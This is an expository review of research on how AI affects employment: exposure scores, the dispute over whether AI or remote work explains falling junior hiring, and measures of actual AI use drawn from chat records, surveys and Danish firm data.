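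Exposure scores for language models still put the picker near the bottom. The table applies definitions from several studies to a picker whose headset gives instructions and tracks each item. Its entries are not published results for pickers.

| Measure | Where the picker would probably fall | Does it show whether the software uses AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model exposure score | Near the bottom | No, it ignores the software in use |
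| Piasna's question about computerised systems | Strong influence | No |
| Smart tools (Arntz and colleagues) | High, since the headset receives instructions automatically | No |
| "AI exposure" in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* | Exposed, through task allocation and tracking | No, it combines them with AI systems |

A more precise approach is to ask workers what the software does. González Vázquez and colleagues describe a 2023 Joint Research Centre survey that did this in Germany and Spain. It found that 4% of German and 11% of Spanish workers followed automated instructions. Digital systems allocated work, shifts or working time for about 10% of German and 20% of Spanish workers. These figures are far below the adoption rates in the OECD employer survey, partly because a firm may use such software for only some of its staff.

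Workers under automated direction were more likely to have monotonous work and tended to have less autonomy and less flexible hours, although the overall link between algorithmic management and poor job quality was mild. This survey would capture the picker's situation well. But González Vázquez and colleagues point out that such systems may or may not use AI, so even this measure shows how software manages people but not how much AI contributes.

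The same problem affects other jobs with low exposure scores. Yu identified 286 American occupations, with about 41 million jobs, that were above the median occupation for difficult conditions and below it on both AI exposure scores. They include housekeeping cleaners, and Yu cites research in hotels where algorithms assign rooms and affect workers' workload and control over their work. Yu concludes that a low score can't show that a job is protected from algorithmic management.

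Including every picker in the AI-exposed group wouldn't separate AI's effect from that of other software. Suppose that pickers in a warehouse without management software collect 90 items an hour. In a second warehouse, a program with fixed rules sends each picker to the nearest shelf and sets a target, which raises the pace to 110. A third uses a model trained on past orders to set the targets, and the pace there is 115. If the warehouses are otherwise alike, AI accounts for 5 of the 25 extra items and ordinary software for the other 20. A study of digital tools that compared the first and third warehouses would find an increase of 25, and attributing all of it to AI would overstate AI's effect fivefold. A study based on language-model exposure would understate AI's effect, because it would class the pickers in all three warehouses as barely exposed.

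## Young workers' hiring: AI, remote work or earlier trends

Studies of young workers' hiring mostly use scores designed to measure exposure to AI, which avoids some of the confusion that general digital measures cause in health studies. Researchers disagree about what else these scores pick up. Young people's job prospects have worsened since 2022 in office jobs that language models can help with, and different economists have linked this to AI, remote work or changes that began before ChatGPT.

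### The gap in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a shortfall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs that grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by June 2026.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers left their employers at a lower rate in both the most and least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that layoffs weren't the main cause. Fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, as new graduates do. Atkinson and Yamco think the effect on overall unemployment has been slight so far.

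For their statistical tests, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in firms that they can follow from 2018. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The gap was 4.8 points for people aged 26 to 30. For older groups it ranged from −1.4 to +3.1 points, and none of these gaps is distinguishable from zero. The economists use experienced workers as a check because many shocks to an occupation should affect them too, but a general hiring freeze mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job.

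Young workers' employment also fell more in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude than in those where they work through tasks with it. This is probably the study's most direct evidence that AI played a role, because remote work or interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement* that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is causing the changes, and they call their results descriptive, not causal. One reason for caution is that their estimates have become less stable when they compare workers within the same firm, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole firm. In August 2025, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth using this method was 11.7 log points (about 11%). With improved data, it was 5.3 log points, which could be due to chance. The estimate for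 the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8 log points.

### Why remote work might hurt beginners

Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes beginners less valuable to a firm, because they need supervision and learn more slowly away from colleagues. In their model, a firm hires juniors partly for the work they do now and partly because they may become seniors. A junior's value to the firm is:

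V_J = (s + λ × V_S) / (r + λ + δ)

Here, s is what the junior produces in a year, minus their wage and the cost of the senior time they take up. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is a senior's value to the firm, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. The model assumes that each extra hire costs more than the last, so the firm hires more of whichever group is worth more to it.

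Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, a junior brings in $10,000 a year after costs, 25% of juniors become seniors and 20% leave each year, and the interest rate is 5%. The junior is then worth ($10,000 + 0.25 × $100,000) / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = $70,000. If hiring costs are the same for both groups, juniors get 70 / 170 = 41% of the jobs. Now suppose remote work makes supervision harder, which cuts the junior's yearly contribution to $4,000, and only 20% become seniors each year. The junior's value falls to about $53,000 and the junior share of jobs to 35%.

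In this example, AI could also lower the junior share to 35% if it did some of the junior's work and cut their contribution to about $1,700, with no change in learning. A fall in the junior share therefore doesn't show which of the two caused it.

There is direct evidence that working apart slows learning. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues showing that engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their coworkers, and that code quality improved most among young or new engineers. The cause of the change in young workers' hiring also matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler think firms could adapt to remote work by managing beginners better, whereas displacement by AI might call for measures such as wage subsidies.

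### Both measures in one regression

To separate the two explanations, Lambert and Schindler used their records of new hires and job adverts in four countries. The hiring records come mainly from LinkedIn profiles. A data company sorts each position into one of seven levels based on the job title and the person's work history, and the researchers counted the bottom two as junior. They compared 2017–19 with 2023–25, using groups defined by occupation and state. The table shows how many percentage points the junior share fell for each standard deviation of exposure.

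| Measure | On its own | With the other measure included |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 | −1.42 |

The estimate for AI shrinks by more than two-thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for remote work barely changes. Putting these figures into the omitted-variable formula gives the overlap between the two measures, r:

−1.34 = −0.41 − 1.42r, so r = 0.93 / 1.42 ≈ 0.65

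−1.69 = −1.42 − 0.41r, so r = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

Both equations give an overlap of about 0.66. This is somewhat lower than the rank correlation of 0.77, which counts every occupation equally, whereas the regression gives more weight to groups with more hires. The overlap is the same in both directions, so the AI estimate shrank much more than the remote-work estimate because the remote-work estimate is over three times as large as the AI estimate in the joint regression. The AI-only regression had wrongly attributed 0.66 times that remote-work estimate to AI.

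The AI estimate of −0.41 has a margin of error of about 0.7, so AI's effect could be anywhere from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3. The AI and remote-work estimates are about 1 point apart, but the margin of error for that difference is probably about 1.3 points, because when two measures overlap this much, an estimate that is too low for one usually goes with an estimate that is too high for the other. The regression is therefore better evidence that remote work matters than that it matters more than AI.

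Lambert and Schindler got similar results within firms, where the AI estimate shrank from −1.59 to −0.45 and the remote-work estimate from −1.88 to −1.57. They also looked at the share of job adverts that ask for no more than three years of experience. For that share, the AI estimate went from −0.63 to +0.11 once they included remote work, while the remote-work estimate stayed at about −1.1.

They also tested whether AI and remote work reinforce each other, as they might if remote work makes AI easier to introduce. In the state data on hires, the combined fall was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The other three comparisons showed almost no interaction. This is evidence against the idea that AI harms juniors more where remote work is common, but only if exposure scores reflect where firms actually use AI.

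### How much depends on the AI measure

Lambert and Schindler simulated a noisy AI score and found low misattribution rates, but those rates depend on a strict definition. They counted a simulated result as misattribution only if the remote-work estimate was statistically significant, the AI estimate wasn't, and the remote-work estimate was at least three times the AI estimate.

Smaller errors were common. In the simulation for hires, AI's true effect was −1.83 points and remote work's was zero. When the noise was as large as the signal, the typical estimates were −0.93 for AI and −0.79 for remote work, so the regression attributed more than 40% of AI's effect to remote work. When the noise was half as large, it attributed about a fifth. Random noise therefore probably can't produce results as lopsided as the real ones, but it could make AI's share look considerably smaller than it is.

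The results also depend on the choice of AI score. The table shows the joint estimates for the three scores that Lambert and Schindler tried, each with the same remote-work measure. Anthropic's index is based on what people ask Claude to do.

| AI score | Hires: AI | Hires: remote work | Adverts: AI | Adverts: remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou | −0.41 | −1.42 | +0.11 | −1.12 |
| Felten | −1.14 | −0.90 | +0.39 | −1.33 |
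| Anthropic's index | +0.26 | −1.83 | −0.13 | −0.97 |

When AI exposure is measured with the Felten score, AI has a clear effect on the junior share of hires, with an estimate slightly larger than that for remote work. This is the only significant AI estimate in the table, whereas all six remote-work estimates are significant. The Felten result may partly reflect cognitive work in general, since Rai found that the score closely tracks cognitive ability. Lambert and Schindler put more emphasis on a version that adds an interaction between AI and remote work. In that version, the remote-work estimate is larger in 21 of 24 comparisons across different measures and both kinds of data.

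Office and administrative support jobs influence the result much more than any other occupational group. When Lambert and Schindler leave them out, the estimates become −0.88 for AI and −1.11 for remote work in the state data, and −1.03 and −1.14 in the firm data. Both firm-data estimates are clearly different from zero. Leaving out computer jobs changes almost nothing, so the technology layoffs of late 2022 don't explain the findings.

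Bookkeeping clerks belong to a group in which many jobs are highly exposed to AI but less often remote. The junior share in these jobs apparently fell by less than their AI exposure would predict, which counts against AI as the explanation. But the junior share may be a poor measure of what happens to clerks, because a firm that stops hiring both junior and senior clerks can leave the share unchanged even though beginners can no longer get hired there.

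### Firms that offered remote work

Exposure scores describe occupations, so Lambert and Schindler also looked at what firms did. They compared firms that had advertised at least one remote or hybrid job in 2021–22 with firms whose mix of jobs had similar AI and remote-work exposure. The junior share of hires fell by 1.28 points more in the first group, or 1.00 point more when they also held both exposure scores constant. The junior share of adverts fell by a similar amount more, 1.33 and 0.97 points respectively.

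This is stronger evidence than an exposure score alone, since it shows a difference between firms with similar jobs. But firms choose whether to offer remote work, and those that do may differ in other ways that affect whom they hire. Schubert also found that remote work later led firms to adopt generative AI, so some of the fall in firms that offered remote work may have come through AI. Comparing firms with similar AI exposure doesn't rule this out, because they may use AI to very different degrees. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent data on firms' use of AI, so they couldn't run the same test for it.

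They also compared occupations within states by how many adverts offered remote work. The estimate was −1.98 points without the remote-work exposure score and −0.13 with it. The two measures are nearly the same at that level, so the regression can't separate them, and the smaller estimate is weak evidence about the effect of remote work.

### The reply from the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work measure to test whether remote work explained the gap in the payroll data. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

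| Held constant | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Share of adverts that offer remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote-work adverts together | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI. Holding remote work constant reduces this gap by about 15%, whereas it reduces the AI estimate in Lambert and Schindler's data by about 70%. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, so remote work is unlikely to explain it there.

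The economists then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and got the opposite result. When they left out remote work, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a 1.06-point fall in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025. When they included it, the fall grew to 1.52 points, and remote work was associated with a rise of 0.59 points.

The replication has a weakness of its own in its 2019 baseline. The AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 relative to 2019 and statistically significant, so the junior share in AI-exposed occupations rose relative to other occupations between those years. Starting from 2019 therefore makes the later decline look larger. Measured from 2018, the fall to 2025 is 0.93 points instead of 1.52. The estimate for 2022, a year that was mostly over when ChatGPT was released, is −0.64, so a good part of the decline since 2019 can't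 be due to generative AI.

The two studies also differ in their data and their definition of a junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the payroll records of mostly larger firms and define juniors by age. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and define juniors by job level, which makes about two-thirds of American hires in 2019 junior. A 45-year-old who becomes a receptionist could therefore count as junior only in the profile data, and a 24-year-old consultant only in the payroll data. Because the replication changed both the data and the definition, it can't show which change reversed the result. A fairer test would apply the same definition to both datasets, but neither team reports one.

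Neither remote work nor AI fully fits the timing. Lambert and Schindler show that the share of job adverts offering remote work rose about fourfold in the pandemic and has been broadly stable since 2022. The payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, so remote work could explain it only if firms took years to adjust their hiring. Some delay is plausible, since firms may need time to notice that their remote beginners aren't learning. AI use grew over the same years, which fits a widening gap better. But in the more exposed occupations, the share of adverts open to people with little experience began to fall around 2020, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause.

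### British adverts and pay

A third test uses British data, although these cover workers of all ages. Henseke and colleagues used official counts of online job adverts by occupation, local area and quarter. New adverts fell in the more AI-exposed occupations after 2022, but this link disappeared once the researchers held remote work constant. They measured remote work as the share of full-time employees in each occupation who mainly worked from home in 2021–22.

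Even without accounting for remote work, the timing doesn't point clearly to AI. Relative to less exposed occupations, adverts in the more AI-exposed occupations were 0.24 to 0.31 log points higher in 2017–19 than just before ChatGPT's release. That difference had disappeared by the third quarter of 2020, so relative adverts in the more exposed occupations fell further at the start of the pandemic than they have since ChatGPT's release.

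The pay advantage of the more exposed occupations also began to shrink before ChatGPT's release. It shrank by about 3% of hourly pay between 2017 and 2021, stayed roughly level until 2023, and began shrinking again in 2024. By early 2026 it was about 4.5% smaller than in 2022. Henseke and colleagues think the renewed fall fits the gradual spread of AI better than a sudden change when ChatGPT was released, but they don't attribute it to AI.

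The British evidence supports Lambert and Schindler's warning that AI exposure and remote work are hard to separate. It doesn't settle what happened to beginners, because total adverts can fall while the share open to beginners stays the same. Britain is the only country where Lambert and Schindler found that both measures still had a clear effect on the junior share of hires in the state data, with estimates of −1.28 for remote work and −0.92 for AI.

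### Education

In the payroll data, education weakens the AI explanation more than remote work does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold constant the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls by about half, from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it only slightly further, to 8.0 points, and it is no longer statistically significant.

This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates' job prospects. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, for example, so recent graduates may have been less well prepared than earlier ones. But language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so AI might itself reduce the demand for young graduates. Holding the share of graduates constant would then remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two estimates as a range, but another confounder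 could put the true effect outside it.

These explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no mostly graduate occupations with very low AI exposure for comparison. The researchers therefore looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates. Where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. Where fewer than 30% have one, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and this difference extended to workers up to age 30.

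A decline in the quality of university education would not easily explain the pattern in occupations with few graduates. The pattern in graduate jobs is harder to explain by AI, unless AI has affected nearly all of them. Even the estimate of 9.1 points has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the data are compatible with education explaining all of the gap or none of it.

Lambert and Schindler's regressions don't hold education constant. Jobs that people can do from home also employ many graduates, so the remote-work estimate might shrink too if education were held constant. They calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to cancel their separate AI and remote-work estimates for the junior share of hires. To cancel the remote-work estimate, it would have to explain about 8% of the remaining variation in both remote-work exposure and the junior share. The equivalent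 figure for the AI estimate is 2%. The remote-work estimate is therefore harder to overturn, but education might be strong enough to do it.

### Interest rates and earlier trends

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that interest rates made almost no difference to the gap, whereas Frank and colleagues found that AI's apparent effect depended heavily on whether they included interest rates. The findings may conflict because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how each occupation had responded to interest rates before 2020, which mostly reflect industries that produce goods, such as construction. The rate rises of 2022 may have affected office jobs differently, for example by making it harder for technology companies to raise money. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is a stronger argument against interest rates as the explanation.

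Frank and colleagues also found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, and the payroll data show this too. During the pandemic, young workers' employment did much better in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, probably because office workers could work from home. Compared with 2018–19, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30.

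According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the first 13 points of this fall cancelled the pandemic gain and returned the most exposed occupations to about their 2018–19 position by November 2022. The other 17 points came after ChatGPT's release and took these occupations well below that position. The economists argue that the decline would have stopped in late 2022 if it had only been a return to normal.

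This argument makes a purely temporary pandemic effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that anything changed when ChatGPT arrived. The most exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before the release, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 0.40 points a month. On these averages, the decline didn't speed up. A cause that began around 2020 and continued, such as the move to remote work, would fit this steady fall. So would two separate causes in succession, first the end of the pandemic boom and then AI. The payroll data alone can't rule out either explanation.

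### Other data

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and occupations with high AI exposure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the survey it was only 2.2 points, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

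In professional services, information and finance, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs is similar in the two sources, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 points in the survey. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in those sectors grew 24.5 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while in the payroll data it grew 7.4 points less. The payroll data contain relatively more finance and professional services, but giving each sector its national weight would reduce the overall payroll gap only to about 11 points.

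Some of the disagreement comes from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights respondents in 2024. The overall gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points when the researchers count all respondents equally. The fall in young people's employment therefore seems real in white-collar industries, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole American economy.

Junior hiring has also fallen outside the United States. In Lambert and Schindler's records, the junior share of hires fell from late 2022 in all four countries, to roughly 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level. They see the shared timing, in economies with different institutions and immigration rules, as a sign of a common cause. AI and remote work both reached all four countries, so the timing doesn't show which was the cause. In Canada, the estimates from the state data on hires were −1.70 points for remote work and −0.08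 for AI.

### What each side has established

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have shown that young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell behind in a large group of American firms because of reduced hiring, and that remote work explains little of this in those firms. They haven't shown that AI caused it. Their strongest evidence for AI is the age pattern combined with the concentration of losses where people use AI to automate tasks. The main reasons for doubt are education and the steady decline since 2020.

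Lambert and Schindler have shown that a study of the junior share of hires can greatly overstate AI's effect if it leaves out remote work. In their main comparison, AI's estimated effect was more than three times as large when remote work was left out. Their evidence that remote work reduces junior hiring is fairly strong, since it includes firms that actually offered remote work. They don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on employment, and their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025.

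Both findings could be true. Remote work may have led firms to prefer experienced people for many kinds of job, while AI may have reduced hiring of people in their early twenties for tasks it can automate. Lambert and Schindler's measure would mainly pick up the first change, and the second would show up more clearly in the payroll data.

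## Measuring AI use instead of exposure

The payroll and hiring records behind the dispute over young workers don't show which employers used AI, so both teams had to infer it from occupations. To compare users with non-users directly, researchers need data on who uses AI. They have three kinds: records of conversations with AI assistants, surveys of workers, and official surveys of firms.

### What each source records

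The best-known dataset based on conversation records is the Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025. A program reads anonymised Claude conversations and matches each one to the O\*NET task it most resembles. Adding up the matches shows which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude.

These records cover far more activity than any survey, but they show tasks, not the jobs of the people doing them. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying its users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to what they did with Claude (Anthropic 2026). Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. When a manager asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet, the session probably counts towards another occupation. The records also include personal use, which makes up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

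Surveys of workers can cover the whole workforce, including people who never use AI. But Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that each round is often too small to give reliable rates for detailed occupations. AI use also appears more concentrated in a few tasks in chat records than in surveys. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues in which the top 5% of tasks account for 57% of use in chat records but only 19% in a survey of workers. This gap is partly due to how conversations are matched to tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to "edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations with only 1.6% of workers.

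The share of firms that report using AI in official surveys depends on the question. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024. About 31% of firms used at least one of four "core" technologies, such as machine learning or voice recognition, and another 23% didn't know whether they did. In 2024 about half reported using generative AI. But in Denmark's separate official survey of firms' IT use, 15% of firms used AI in 2023. Some firms that count as non-adopters in one survey would probably count as adopters in another.

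### Combining what AI could do with what people use it for

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study published by Anthropic, built a score called observed exposure. It starts from the tasks that the Eloundou ratings count as exposed, with or without added software. A task then counts as covered only if people bring it to Claude often enough for work. The score for an occupation is:

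observed exposure = Σ_t s_t × c_t × w_t

Here s_t is the share of working time that task t takes up, and c_t is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if it isn't. The weight w_t is 1 if people hand the whole task over to Claude and 0.5 if they work through it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory give automation more weight because they expect it to affect jobs more.

Take an invented bookkeeping clerk who spends time on four tasks:

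| Task | Share of time | Could AI halve the time? | How people use Claude for it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices | 40% | Yes | Hand it over | 0.40 |
| Writing to customers | 20% | Yes | Work through it together | 0.10 |
| Reconciling accounts | 30% | Yes | Hardly at all | 0 |
| Sorting post | 10% | No | Not at all | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.50, although AI could speed up tasks that take 90% of the clerk's time. This gap is often large in real data. In computer and mathematical jobs, AI could speed up 94% of tasks, according to the Eloundou ratings, but Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, have zero observed exposure.

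Massenkoff and McCrory checked the score against official forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, forecast growth was 0.6 points lower, while the Eloundou ratings alone showed no such link. This is modest support for the score, since the check uses forecasts rather than actual job growth, and the forecasters may have had similar ideas about which jobs AI threatens.

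They also compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among workers who scored zero. The gap hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and they estimate they would have detected a change of about 1 percentage point. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about 14%, which was only just statistically significant.

The difference in education that made the payroll gap hard to interpret remains when researchers replace an exposure score with observed exposure, which takes account of actual AI use. Before ChatGPT, 17.4% of workers in the exposed group had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of those with zero exposure, and the exposed group earned 47% more.

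Massenkoff and McCrory had to make many choices, such as how much use is enough for a task to count. They found that occupations kept nearly the same ranking whichever choices they made. But every version uses the same Claude conversations, so this doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with other data.

### Who happens to be on the platform

Suppose 100 software developers and 100 clerks each do ten tasks a day with AI. Sixty of the developers use Claude, but only ten of the clerks do, because the others use an assistant that came with their employer's office software. Claude's records would contain 600 developer tasks and 100 clerk tasks a day. A researcher with only those records might conclude that developers use AI six times as much as clerks, although both groups use it equally.

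Yin and Ogut measured this problem by dividing an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation's share of conversations equals its share of employment. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer version and 3.4% of American employment, a ratio of about 9. In the version that businesses connect to their own software, they account for 52% of conversations, a ratio of about 15. Food preparation jobs account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of 0.08.

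Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression repeatedly on 13.1 million records of American workers from 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the conversation data. They used several releases of the Anthropic Economic Index and data from Microsoft Copilot. The choice of source changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of up to 1.9. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points with the latest release.

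In all three releases that report both, the estimates from Claude's consumer version were negative and those from its business version were positive, though the business estimates were not distinguishable from zero. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to who uses each version, since the same program classified both sets of conversations. But people may also use the two versions for different things, which could explain some of the reversal. Massenkoff and McCrory, for example, increasingly see the main tasks of customer service representatives in the business data, where companies can build AI into their own systems.

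Yin and Ogut then corrected the scores by dividing each one by ψ, so that each occupation has its weight in the workforce instead of its weight on the platform. The table shows the percentage-point change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Outcome and score | With platform weights | With workforce weights |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.010 |
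| Employment, Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.110 |
| Forecast job growth 2024–34, observed exposure | −0.70 | −0.38 |

The correction shrinks the employment estimate by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for Copilot. It also shrinks the link with forecast growth by 45%. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely, which would explain why its estimate changes less.

However, the correction may go too far. In observed exposure, a task counts as covered once its use passes a threshold, and further conversations don't raise the score. Programmers being overrepresented by a factor of nine or fifteen therefore doesn't mean their scores are too high by the same factor, and dividing by the full ratio could penalise them too much. The correction also favours large occupations. It puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top of the ranking. Cashiers seem unlikely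 to be among the occupations most exposed to language models, and they may rank so high because there are so many of them.

The near-zero estimate therefore shows that the original result was fragile, but it isn't good evidence that AI has had no effect on employment. Six of the ten scores also showed a pre-trend, so neither version is a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

Surveys don't resolve the disagreement. When Yin and Ogut replaced the platform data with workers' reports of using AI at work, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with forecast growth 1.67 points higher. Higher observed exposure had been associated with lower growth, so the two measures of actual use give opposite results.

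Platform selection may also explain why clerks seem to use so little AI. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared seven exposure scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The scores ranked occupations in roughly the same order as Claude use did, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.64. But no score explained more than about 13% of the variation in how much people used Claude for each occupation's tasks. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of use, while payroll clerks and data entry keyers appeared much less than their scores predicted. Adhikari thinks rigid payroll systems and compliance rules hold clerks back. But clerks might equally be using another company's assistant, and Claude's usage records can't show which explanation is right. The same uncertainty affects the finding that young workers' losses concentrate where people use Claude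 to automate tasks, because it also depends on how Claude's users behave.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

Surveys are more informative when researchers can link the answers to official records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for workers in 11 Danish occupations that are highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, office clerks, accountants and teachers. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The researchers could link every answer to monthly records of the worker's earnings, hours and occupation.

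Chatbots were already widespread. Even among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide chatbots or offer training, 41% had used a chatbot at work. Among those whose employers did all three, 93% had, and 28% used one daily.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users in workplaces that didn't encourage them, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Krueger found a similar advantage for computer users, which DiNardo and Pischke showed was hard to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard had records of the same people from before ChatGPT, so they could check whether the difference was already there. All of it was, and it didn't grow after ChatGPT arrived. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in the first two years.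 The estimates were also close to zero for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and the earnings of those who moved had grown 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings. Too few people moved to affect average earnings. Chatbots may have helped them get into better-paid work, but the move may also have come first, since people new to an occupation may find a chatbot especially useful.

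Humlum and Vestergaard also tested the claim that AI has reduced hiring of young people. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it had in the American payroll data. But it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in those that didn't, and the same was true of total employment and hiring. With exposure scores alone, the decline would have looked like an effect of AI.

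This comparison is less likely than most to reflect differences between firms, because observable firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. However, many workers in the unencouraged workplaces used chatbots anyway. If employees' own use reduced the need for juniors, the effect would appear in both groups and the comparison would not detect it.

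### Comparing a firm with its own past

Firms usually differ more than this in whether they adopt AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, accounted for these differences by comparing each firm's employment with the trend it was already on. They used the official IT survey to find firms that first reported using AI in 2023, and monthly wage records to follow their employment.

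In an invented example, two firms each had 80 employees at the end of 2022. The first had been growing by 5% a year and adopted AI, while the second had been growing by 1% a year and did not adopt it. Two years later, the first had 84 employees and the second had 81.

| | Expected from its own trend | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 88.2 | 84 | −4.8% |
| Non-adopter | 81.6 | 81 | −0.7% |

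Relative to its own trend, the adopter fell behind by about 4 percentage points more than the non-adopter did. It still grew more, so a simple comparison would suggest that AI added jobs. Measuring each firm against its own trend removes the lasting differences between them, including the fact that the faster-growing firm was more likely to buy AI.

In the Danish data, employment at adopters was about 6% below its own trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to non-adopters in the same industry. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend. These firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment at adopters fell 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others, and wages did not respond. Larger adopters kept their total employment on trend but moved some of it out of the exposed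 occupations, a change that a study of total headcount would miss.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, because a firm's use of AI and its hiring may both follow from the same strategy. Comparing the firm with its past can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the strategy if both began at the same time.

The method also assumes that the trend estimated from 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic, would have continued for almost three more years. If adopters had been growing unusually fast and were about to slow down anyway, they would have fallen below that trend even without AI. An error in the slope of a trend produces a gap that widens steadily, and the Danish gap did widen at a roughly steady rate. To explain the whole gap, the estimated trend for adopters would have to be too steep by about 4 percentage points a year relative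 to non-adopters. That is a large error for an average, though less implausible for small firms, where a few hires can change the growth rate a lot.

The concentration of the fall in exposed occupations is evidence that AI caused it. But those are mostly office jobs, and firms may have been hiring unusually many office workers in 2021–22. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), an earlier version of the study, found a fall of about 8% after two years, or about 14% after reweighting the non-adopters to resemble the adopters.

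These results are hard to reconcile with those of Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect on employment in the same country by the end of 2024. The central bank's study follows firms that had reported AI use by 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard group workplaces by what their workers said in late 2024, when some employers may have only just started to encourage chatbots. They also cover only 11 occupations. Small firms could account for some of the difference too, if they carry less weight in the workplace sample. The central bank's gap was still widening in 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, but it was already about 6% at the end of 2024, so the extra year doesn't explain the whole difference.

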